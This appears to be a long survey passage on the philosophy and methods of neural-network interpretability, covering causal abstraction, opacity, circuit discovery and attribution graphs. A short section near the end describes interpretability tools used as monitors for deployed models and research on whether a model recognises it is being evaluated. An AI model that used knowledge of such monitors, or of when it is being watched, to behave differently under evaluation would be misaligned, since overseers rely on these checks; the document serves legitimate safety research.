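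Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined single neurons in three newer models with one to two billion weights. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The method worked for 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

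Such alternatives were common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 questions) and rarer when it had been more confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming, but it is plausible because a small change almost anywhere in the model can reverse a close decision. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily a model can be made to err than of how many mechanisms it has for producing the right answer.

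Circuits with different structures may also implement the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites an earlier finding of this kind, although the paper's own circuits turned out not to be interchangeable. A circuit is a list of connections, which is not yet an explanation, so two different circuits don't always give two rival explanations.

### Do we need a single explanation?

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory if it fits some rival theory equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe the world using different basic quantities, but they predict the same result for every experiment. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. A pragmatist would likewise accept any explanation of a network that lets people predict and control what the network does.

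The comparison with mechanics doesn't fit most explanations of networks. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every possible experiment, whereas two explanations that have passed the same tests may predict different results for an experiment nobody has run. The "or" and XOR readings of neuron p gave the same predictions for all four inputs but different ones for the swap. A pragmatist who wants to edit that network has to know which reading is right, and can find out with one more experiment. Pluralism makes sense when two explanations predict the same results for every intervention that anyone might care about, but until then a tie is mainly a reason to keep testing.

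Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation that passes the causal tests. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. The simplest explanation can also be incomplete. The three-connection circuit in GPT-2 is by far the smallest for its task, but it is probably that small because it uses a shortcut that leaves out most of what the network does.

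Stricter tests look more promising. Méloux and colleagues suggest using the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and a justification for leaving out any component. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers also need an alignment that gives each variable its own separate part of the network.

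Changing what counts as a different explanation may also help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the same algorithm found in two layers should count as one interpretation. The two XOR algorithms that both passed the causal test would still count as two, unless they turned out to be equivalent.

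### A stone that computes

So far, the tests have excluded some explanations, but not enough to single one out. A more radical objection is that they may not exclude any. Philosophers first made this kind of argument about ordinary objects.

A very simple program might switch a light between red and green. A stone warming in the sun passes through four physical states, s₁ to s₄. If we call the stone "red" in s₁ and s₃, and "green" in s₂ and s₄, it goes through the same steps as the program. Putnam used this kind of reasoning in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program. Both were objecting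 to the idea that having a mind is just a matter of running the right program.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a program takes more than going through a matching sequence of states. A program also has rules for cases that never came up, such as a pedestrian pressing a button, and an object implements the program only if it would have followed them. Most programs also have several variables, and each needs its own part of the object. The stone meets neither condition, because we invented the labels after the fact and applied them to the stone as a whole.

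Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements. Interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances, and each variable of the algorithm has its own part of the network. Causal abstraction therefore seemed safe from Putnam's argument.

### Any algorithm in any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these requirements are not enough. DAS normally uses a rotation as its alignment map, the function that converts a layer's activations into coordinates for the algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function instead. If researchers use that freedom, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

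1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over per layer.
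5. The network solves the task.

The proof is easiest to follow with the puzzle from earlier in which B₁ is 1 if two shapes match, B₂ is 1 if two faces match, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. Suppose a layer has three neurons. The alignment map for this layer works as follows:

1. *Number the inputs.* Input 5 produces some activation vector, and the map converts it into (5, 5, 5). It converts the vector for input 9 into (9, 9, 9). The map is reversible so far, because different inputs have different vectors. The first coordinate stands for B₁, since anyone who knows the input can work out B₁ from it. The second stands for B₂ in the same way, and the third is a spare.
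2. *Make a swap.* To copy B₂ from input 9 into a run on input 5, replace the second coordinate. The result is (5, 9, 5). No input produces this combination, so we may still choose which activation vector it stands for.
3. *Choose a vector that gives the right answer.* Take B₁ from input 5 and B₂ from input 9, and work out the algorithm's answer. If it is "yes", let (5, 9, 5) stand for some activation vector that makes the network answer "yes". By condition 3, such a vector exists. In fact there are more of them than there are swaps, so each swap can have a vector to itself and the map remains reversible.

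Repeating this for the other layers gives an IIA of 100% for the whole algorithm, even though the network computes very little of what the algorithm describes. In step 3, the person building the map runs the algorithm and then looks for an activation vector that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The network only has to compute the answer from that vector.

Condition 5 is needed because the map changes nothing in runs without an intervention, so the network's output must already match the algorithm's. The theorem implies that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps gives no reason to prefer one algorithm over another that solves the same task, but it does not imply that a network that adds numbers implements a chess program.

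The other conditions are idealised but fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet condition 2, if one ignores rounding. Condition 3 can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, because there may be words that no final vector ranks first, but this seems to be rare. Rounding is also a problem for step 3, because a computer can store only finitely many activation vectors and may run out of unused ones. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one.

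### Finding the algorithm in random weights

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks, to see how closely they could match a network to an algorithm. On the equality puzzle, linear maps had matched the algorithm well in the first two layers of a small network but much worse in the third, which suggested that the third layer no longer held B₁ and B₂ in a usable form. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers depended on using linear maps.

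They then repeated this with a network with random weights, which could not solve the puzzle. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on inputs it had not seen in training. The theorem does not cover such a network, because the network fails condition 5. But IIA is measured only on runs with interventions, where a flexible map can compensate for what the network cannot do.

The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines which name is the answer. In models with random weights, the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% at every size. It could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never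 learned the task.

The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA before the first step and throughout training. The IIA of a linear map instead rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Non-linear maps with one or two layers also reached 100% eventually.

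Not every attempt succeeded. One algorithm for the equality puzzle stores the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step. Its IIA stayed at chance, about 50%, with every kind of map. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist for the trained network, and the researchers found signs that the hidden layers contain the first object. They suspect their map was not flexible enough.

### Which maps should count?

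The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map can't send each swap to whatever vector gives the right answer. Its values on enough ordinary activations determine all its other values. In the Pythia results, the scores of linear maps also depended on what the model had learned, which makes these maps seem trustworthy.

A linear map can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do, but an unrestricted map finds a variable whether or not it is there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They say the Pythia results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they know of no formal argument that would justify this. They also note that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn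 a little of the task.

Using only linear maps would not make explanations unique either. Méloux and colleagues matched variables only to groups of neurons, without any rotation, and still found 159 mappings. Restricting the maps helps answer the claim that every algorithm passes, but several algorithms can still pass.

A second response is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about large probes, and they proposed several ways to weigh accuracy against complexity but never agreed on one. There is no obvious way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map.

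A more practical standard is to compare how well a map does on trained and random networks. If it does as well on random weights, its success is no evidence about what training produced. By this standard, the linear map provides some evidence about how Pythia identifies indirect objects, but the eight-layer map provides none. A small non-linear map could also pass, so the standard doesn't assume that representations are linear. But passing only shows that training made the algorithm easier to find, and training may have made a rival algorithm easier to find too.

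Requiring a map to work on new inputs also seems reasonable. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its IIA was low. The map had probably learned which activations make the model output each particular name, which doesn't help with new names. If it had found a variable that the model itself used for the order of the names, changing the names should have affected its IIA much less.

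However, the result depends greatly on how much the new inputs differ from the training data. The same kinds of map did very well on new inputs that resembled the training data, even in networks with random weights. A sufficiently flexible map can learn a general rule just as a network can, so it might generalise because the map itself, not the network, solves the task. A test on new inputs is therefore more convincing when combined with the comparison to random weights.

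Geiger and colleagues, who hold that there is no computation without abstraction, accept the theorem and keep their definition. They describe the result as a stronger version of Putnam's argument and compare it to theorems showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain some structure corresponding to its environment. Those theorems also allow the correspondence to be arbitrarily strange. Geiger and colleagues think even a strange map meets an interventionist's requirements for a causal explanation. For each question of the form "what if this variable had been different?", some intervention on the network produces the predicted result, and one variable can be changed without changing the others.

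This control is real but easy to get. Somebody could run the algorithm on a separate computer and overwrite the network's final activations with the result. They would have the same control over the network's answers, but nobody would say that the network had carried out the algorithm. In the construction behind the theorem, the alignment map does the computing, as the separate computer does in this example.

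Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. A network may implement an algorithm in their minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of what the network does. They argue that people rarely want to explain a single, precisely defined behaviour of one system at one moment. People have seen only a small sample of the system's behaviour and want to know about the rest, and they may also want to predict what it will do after further training. A task such as summarising a text has no exact boundaries, so no list of examples covers it. An algorithm that fits only through a contrived map doesn't help with any of this. In their view, the right restrictions on maps depend on what people want to predict, and may differ between brains and artificial networks.

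They also remark that contrived maps are hard to find in practice, and that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with many-layered reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that stayed at 50%, but for indirect object identification, training found perfect maps in models with random weights. Geiger and colleagues warn that more powerful tools for locating variables can overfit more easily, so it is more important to test whether a result holds for new kinds of input.

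Separating implementation from explanation is sensible, but it leaves the original question unanswered. A network nearly always counts as implementing the algorithm, and how well the algorithm explains the network's behaviour becomes a matter of degree, judged by predictions about new cases. This is good enough for engineers, but less satisfying for anyone who hoped causal abstraction could be used to determine which of two algorithms a network is really using when both predict the same behaviour.

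Some philosophers would look for the missing restriction in an account of representation. On this approach, a network implements an algorithm only if its internal states have the right contents, and something besides their causal role determines those contents. If content depends on a history of learning, for example, a network with random weights has no contents and implements nothing, however well a map fits. This excludes the random Pythia models. It helps less with trained networks, because training rewards correct answers without directly favouring one way of reaching them. The approach also rules out explaining content by causal abstraction alone, as Geiger and colleagues do when they let a network's state inherit its content from the variable it is aligned with. On their account, if every algorithm for a task can be aligned with the network, its states inherit far too many contents.

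## Does full access to a network make it understandable?

Even if better tests ruled out all but one explanation of a network, that explanation might be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. Philosophers of science had already encountered this problem in computer simulations. The people who build a climate model write all of its code, yet they often can't tell which part of it is responsible for a good or bad result.

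### Opaque to whom, and for how long?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the usual definition of opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

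The network that adds modulo 113 was opaque in the first sense until Nanda and colleagues found that it uses rotations. Their finding changed people's knowledge without changing the network's weights. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are opaque in the second sense, because no human can examine and justify every step.

Whether this applies to language models depends on which elements are relevant. Humphreys points out that a step in a proof can matter to one mathematician and be too trivial for another to mention. Every multiplication in GPT-2 small is relevant to someone checking that the hardware made no mistake. Someone who wants to know why the model answers "Paris" may need only a few facts about heads and MLP layers, but has to find them first. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that someone with a record of how every molecule in a glass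 of water moved would have a huge amount of data but no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

Other philosophers have questioned parts of this account. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This fits GPT-2 small, since researchers have described its circuits for a few tasks but know little about the rest. Beisbart (2021) agrees in *Opacity thought through* that simulations contain too many computations for a person to follow, but considers Humphreys's definition too narrow. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person trying to understand them.

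How understandable a network is sometimes depends on who is reading it. GPT-6 Astra recovered a working program from a network whose weights were written by hand, which would take a person far longer. But it misunderstood a game when the weights came from training, so a better reader does not remove all of the difficulty.

### Three kinds of transparency

"Knowing how a program works" can mean several things, which Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates into three kinds of transparency:

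| Transparency | What one knows | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | The training algorithm is known, the learned one only in outline for a few tasks |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | The code is short and public, but what the network learned is in its weights |
| Run | What happened in one run, on particular hardware and data | Anyone with a copy of the network can record it |

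Each kind helps to catch different errors. Climate models contain many patches that have no theoretical justification but make the program work, and these obscure which algorithm the program follows. Cosmologists discovered coding errors only when they compared two software packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal that.

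Creel argues that one can have any of the three without the others. Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. GPT-2 small does roughly one multiplication per weight for every token it processes. At one multiplication a second, a person would need nearly four years per token, and about 220 years for a model with 7 billion weights. The person would then know that "Paris" got the highest score but might not know why. Creel makes the same point about smaller networks, where tracing every neuron is feasible. One can predict how such a network will classify a picture without knowing why it succeeds or how much each neuron contributed, and so still lack functional transparency.

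Interventions can contribute to all three kinds of transparency. Patching activations between a pair of prompts shows which activations mattered in those runs. If the same heads matter across many prompts, researchers learn something about the network's structure. Functional transparency also requires a proposed algorithm and evidence that the network follows it rather than a rival algorithm.

Philosophers also distinguish between *how* a network learned and *what* it learned. Nobody has traced how 20 million games of Othello shaped each weight of Othello-GPT, which would require a record of the order of the games, but researchers found that the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours". Someone could also understand the training process perfectly without knowing which patterns in the data the network had picked up. For a large language model, both remain mostly unknown, and interventions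 on the finished network mainly help to find out what it learned.

### Is size the problem?

People blame the opacity of networks on several properties, including their size, their non-linear steps and the lack of any assigned meaning for their neurons. One way to test these explanations is to add each property to a model that is easy to follow. The rule "refuse the loan if income is below 20,000, unless savings are above 50,000" is non-linear and uses continuous quantities, but it is easy to understand. It would stay clear if one of the quantities were an artificial combination of others, such as the ratio of debt to income. With a million such rules, however, no one could say why the model refused a particular loan without a long search. Some philosophers conclude that size alone is enough to make a model's decisions opaque, and that the other properties are not.

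Size could plausibly make a million unrelated rules hard to understand, but a multiplication table with a million entries is easy to understand. Size seems to make something hard to understand only when no much shorter description is nearly as accurate. The network that adds modulo 113 has many thousands of weights, but a sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in its logits. Leaving out the other 5% keeps the formula short enough for people to remember. For large language models, nobody knows how short a description could be before it left out something important.

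### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner object that saying a language model predicts the next token only re-describes what it does. They recommend treating memorisation as the null hypothesis when a model gives an impressive answer. A student who found the answer key online could pass a test without understanding the subject, and a model might similarly have seen the test during training. Networks have the capacity to memorise in this way, since they can learn the labels for huge sets of examples even when researchers have assigned those labels at random.

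A small network that learned modular addition first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. Later it relied on rotations and succeeded. "It predicts the token after the equals sign" and "it multiplies matrices" were true of the network throughout, so neither description can explain why it improved.

Both statements are still of some use. The training objective helps explain why a network has its mechanisms, much as natural selection helps explain why animals have hearts. It may also help predict some errors, such as a preference for common phrases where a rare one is correct. But it does not describe the steps that lead to an answer, which are what people disagree about when they ask whether a model reasons or remembers.

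Millière and Buckner contrast a neural network, which reveals only numbers when opened, with a mechanical clock, whose workings one can watch. They still think "black box" is too pessimistic a label, because researchers can alter a network's components and learn what each contributes. On this view, full access is valuable more because it allows almost unlimited experiments than because it lets people read the weights.

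### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They criticise a strategy of "divide and conquer", in which each method answers a narrow question. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a system's behaviour around one decision to show which parts of the input mattered most. Kästner and Crook recommend coordinating several kinds of work instead: looking for patterns, dividing the system into functions, locating those functions and systematically disturbing them. Rabiza (2024) likewise proposes to explain opaque AI systems by identifying the components that matter to how the systems work.

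One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify it as a phone. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the picture does not explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of something and to its written name. This finding explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

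CLIP shows why looking inside a network can help. But the explanation depends on one fact about some of the neurons, whereas Kästner and Crook hope to explain how a whole system is organised. They acknowledge that this would take much more time and labour than the narrower methods. CLIP therefore supports the more modest claim that partial knowledge of a network's structure can be enough to foresee a particular kind of failure.

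Ayonrinde and Jaburi are optimistic for a more general reason. Their "Explanatory View Hypothesis" is that a network implicitly contains explanations that people can extract and understand. But even a correct and unique explanation could have a million steps, too many for a person to follow.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Extracting an explanation may also be difficult for computers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) possible sets of heads. Nobody can test them all, so the question is whether a more efficient search can always find the smallest set that performs a given task.

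Full access almost certainly doesn't make a network of MLP layers understandable. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves the network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. So no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit must work on all possible inputs, even checking one candidate may take far too long. Many related problems are also hard, such as finding the smallest set of components to remove or patch to change an output.

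Two common ways around such results, considering only easier cases and accepting an approximate answer, often fail here. Many of the problems stay hard even with restrictions such as few network layers or limited circuit size. For many of the problems, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that would guarantee an answer close to the best one, or even a correct answer with high probability.

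Easier problems are still feasible, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one component it can't do without. Suppose someone lines up GPT-2 small's 144 heads in any order and switches them off from the front. The answer is right with no heads off, and we can assume it is wrong with all of them off. So there must be a place in the line where switching off one more head makes the answer wrong. To find it, one starts by switching off the first 72 heads. If the answer is still right, there is such a place in the second half of the line, and if not, there is one in the first half. Repeatedly halving the range this way finds the place in at most eight tests.

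The heads that are still on just before this point form a working circuit. One of them is definitely necessary, but the circuit may also include a hundred unnecessary heads. The quick method therefore identifies one necessary head and leaves most of the network unexplained.

These theorems are about the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the hardest networks anyone could construct. Programs such as ACDC do find useful circuits, but they don't rule out that a smaller or quite different circuit would do as well. Testing a given circuit on a given set of prompts takes little compute, so a researcher with a good idea of the mechanism can avoid much of the search.

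The limit concerns structural transparency and applies to any searcher, whether a person or a more capable AI. It may therefore be an example of the opacity Alvarado has in mind, which doesn't come from human limitations.

### One prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most ambitious attempt to trace computations in a large commercial model is probably Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works like this:

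1. *Build a substitute for the MLP layers.* The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, it predicts what the MLP layers will output. Each of its features reads the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. *Fit it to one prompt.* They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and add error terms for everything the features get wrong. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
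3. *Calculate the connections.* With attention and normalisation fixed, the features affect one another linearly. The total input to a feature is
   a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + … + error terms + a constant,
   where a₁ is the strength of an earlier feature and w₁ is the weight of its connection. Each product is one arrow in the graph.
4. *Simplify.* A program removes the features and arrows that matter least for the answer, and people group features that seem to do the same job.
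5. *Test.* The researchers change the features' activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from another prompt, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would probably not do this.

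The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. Even a successful graph leaves out much of the computation. Its error terms stand for activity that the features don't capture, and nobody can interpret them. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute without error terms matched the original's top-ranked token only about half the time.

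The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a graph could show information about "Mary" reaching the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads caused the name mover heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

In Creel's terms, an attribution graph mostly provides run transparency, in a form that people can use. Anyone with the model could already record all the activations for the Dallas prompt, but the graph shows a few that matter and how they are connected. It also shows some of what the model learned, such as features for Texas that other prompts can activate too. One graph can't show whether the model usually answers such questions in two steps, which is a question about its algorithm.

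Barez and colleagues compare recent circuits for language models with work from the 1990s that turned small recurrent networks into finite automata. An accurate automaton describes what the network does with every input. Researchers would have to combine a great many graphs to get a comparable description of Haiku.

### Translating activity into text

At the end of 2025, Anthropic still introduced its interpretability research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. A year later, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and would now concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had made better progress with tools that translate a model's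 internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on these tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

An early example is the Activation Oracle, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025. Researchers train a language model to answer questions about its own activations in ordinary language, so they can ask about an internal state without first deciding which features to look for.

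In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why another team changed course in a similar way to Anthropic's. Nanda's example of the work this other team now prefers, where researchers can test on today's models whether a method helps with safety, includes Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers can make progress on that question without knowing how the model does everything else.

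Translating a model's internal state into text reduces a different kind of opacity than a circuit does. An accurate translation describes what the state contains in a particular run, but not how the model computed that state or what later layers will do with it. As with probes, the translation might also include information that the model never uses. The translator is itself a large neural network, so its output comes from a second process that nobody fully understands.

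Such a translator may still be useful. Humphreys mentions an old debate over whether users must know how a scientific instrument works to know that it shows something real. People could trust thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, because they could compare thermometers with one another and with fixed points such as boiling water. Researchers could similarly check translators on states whose content they had already established by intervention. So far they have few such states in large models, and most concern simple things like countries or character counts, not the intentions a safety monitor would look for.

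The change of priorities does not show that language models are essentially opaque. A few years of difficulty are weak evidence that something is impossible, and a team that wants results within 18 months would choose quicker methods even if a complete account were achievable in ten years. But developers replace their models much sooner than ten years, so a model that is fully understandable in principle could still remain opaque, in Humphreys's weaker sense, for as long as anyone uses it.

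## How should a claimed representation be checked?

One way to test a method is to try it on a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the methods of neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor found in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's video game console. The processor has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what each part does.

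### Lesions in a microprocessor

In the lesion experiment, the one closest to ablation, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only some of the games, and a few looked like "Donkey Kong transistors" because only Donkey Kong needed them.

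Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and none is specialised for Donkey Kong. Disabling a transistor stops a game from starting if the game needs that circuit. The lesions correctly identified causes, but "Donkey Kong" was the wrong description of what those causes do, and testing a fourth game would probably have changed the list of transistors that seemed specific to it. The lesions also did not reveal the processor's organisation. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the resulting signals control small stores of data (registers) and a unit that does arithmetic.

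Methods based on recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

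Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game. Matched prompts serve a similar purpose in activation patching. Copying a register's contents from one run to another would also have been more informative than destroying a transistor, because the processor would have continued with the other number. But the experimenter would first have to know which transistors make up a register. The study is therefore a stronger objection to removing components one by one than to interchange interventions, which start from a hypothesis about what the parts are.

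### Transformers with a known program

Researchers can also build transformers whose workings they know. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), who introduced the compiler in *Tracr*, give the example of a program that computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it works like this:

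1. Check each token separately, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Tracr turns this step into an MLP layer.
2. At each position, average these values over all positions up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns this step into an attention head.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds "this token is x", and one holds the running share. If someone claims that a direction represents "this token is x", anyone can look up whether the claim is correct.

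*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the ACDC search program was tested on compiled transformers. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) proposes training a network on pairs of RASP programs and their compiled weights to translate weights back into RASP.

Success on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, because Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that these models often have more layers than they need, a much wider residual stream than usual, and all-or-nothing attention. Lindner and colleagues made their models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped features that the program didn't need and stored the less important ones in superposition.

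Another approach is to train a network until interventions on it have the same effects as interventions on a known program. *MIB*, the benchmark used earlier to compare kinds of variable, includes a model trained to identify indirect objects using a known circuit. Each search method gives every connection a score, and the benchmark measures how often a connection that belongs to the circuit scores higher than one that doesn't. Random scores should give about 0.5.

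The best gradient-based method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, which the gradient methods only approximate, scored 0.28, so it usually ranked the real connections below the others. This method is slow, so the researchers ran it on only a few examples, which may explain the low score. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Without a known circuit to check against, most people would probably have trusted the exact method over the approximation.

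### Scoring methods on ordinary models

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so *MIB* scores methods on them indirectly. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions and, only for methods that locate variables, questions about cities.

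To score a circuit C, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from another input. If m is the logit difference, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component replaced, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and the benchmark summarises the resulting curve of faithfulness against size with two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the whole network. A circuit without GPT-2's negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, may have a faithfulness above 1. This improves the first score but worsens the second.

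Attribution patching with gradients averaged over several points between the two inputs performed best on average. Exact patching did very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, where the area between the curve and 1 was only 0.02, but badly in Qwen-2.5, where the area was 0.49, compared with 0.72 for random circuits.

*MIB* uses interchange interventions to test claims about variables, and its multiple-choice task shows how these can distinguish two candidate variables. Suppose the base question has options labelled A to D, and the source question's correct answer is in second place and labelled Q. If the activations copied from the source carry the answer's position, the model should now answer B, but if they carry its label, it should answer Q. In Llama, DAS, which learns a subspace for each variable, produced the intended answer 77% of the time for position and 94% for the label,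 averaged over layers. Copying the whole vector did so 46% of the time for position and 77% for the label.

DAS did much worse with carrying in addition. In 17 + 25, the sum of the last digits is 12, so 1 carries over to the tens. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. Copying "nothing carries" into the first sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS achieved this kind of change 54% of the time in Llama and 31% in Gemma, which is no better than chance. These models may not have a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that DAS can't find. The benchmark can't distinguish between the two. Testing DAS on a model built to contain a carry variable could at least show whether DAS can find one.

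Arad and colleagues report that later in 2025 one team averaged the scores of four search methods and reached an area under the curve of 2.43 for GPT-2's indirect-object circuits, compared with 1.85 for the benchmark's best method overall. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the examples, and got circuits that behaved more like the whole network. A non-linear variant of DAS did much better than the original on cities, but it scored 53% on carrying, where the added flexibility did not help.

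### What kind of claim does a patch support?

A method can work as intended and still not support the claim that people base on it. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to a model refusing harmful requests:

- *Association*: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- *Intervention*: does changing those activations change how often it refuses? This takes an experiment such as patching.
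- *Counterfactual*: on one particular prompt, the model complied. Would it have refused if its activations had been different?

Joshi and colleagues argue that most patching studies establish only an average effect over the prompts tested. For example, replacing one head's output could make GPT-2 favour the other name on average but have the opposite effect on some prompts.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what it would have answered if layer 5 had contained the activations for "The Colosseum is in". On Pearl's account, answering this takes three steps: inferring from the actual case all the other factors that determined the outcome, making the change, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching carries out only the second step.

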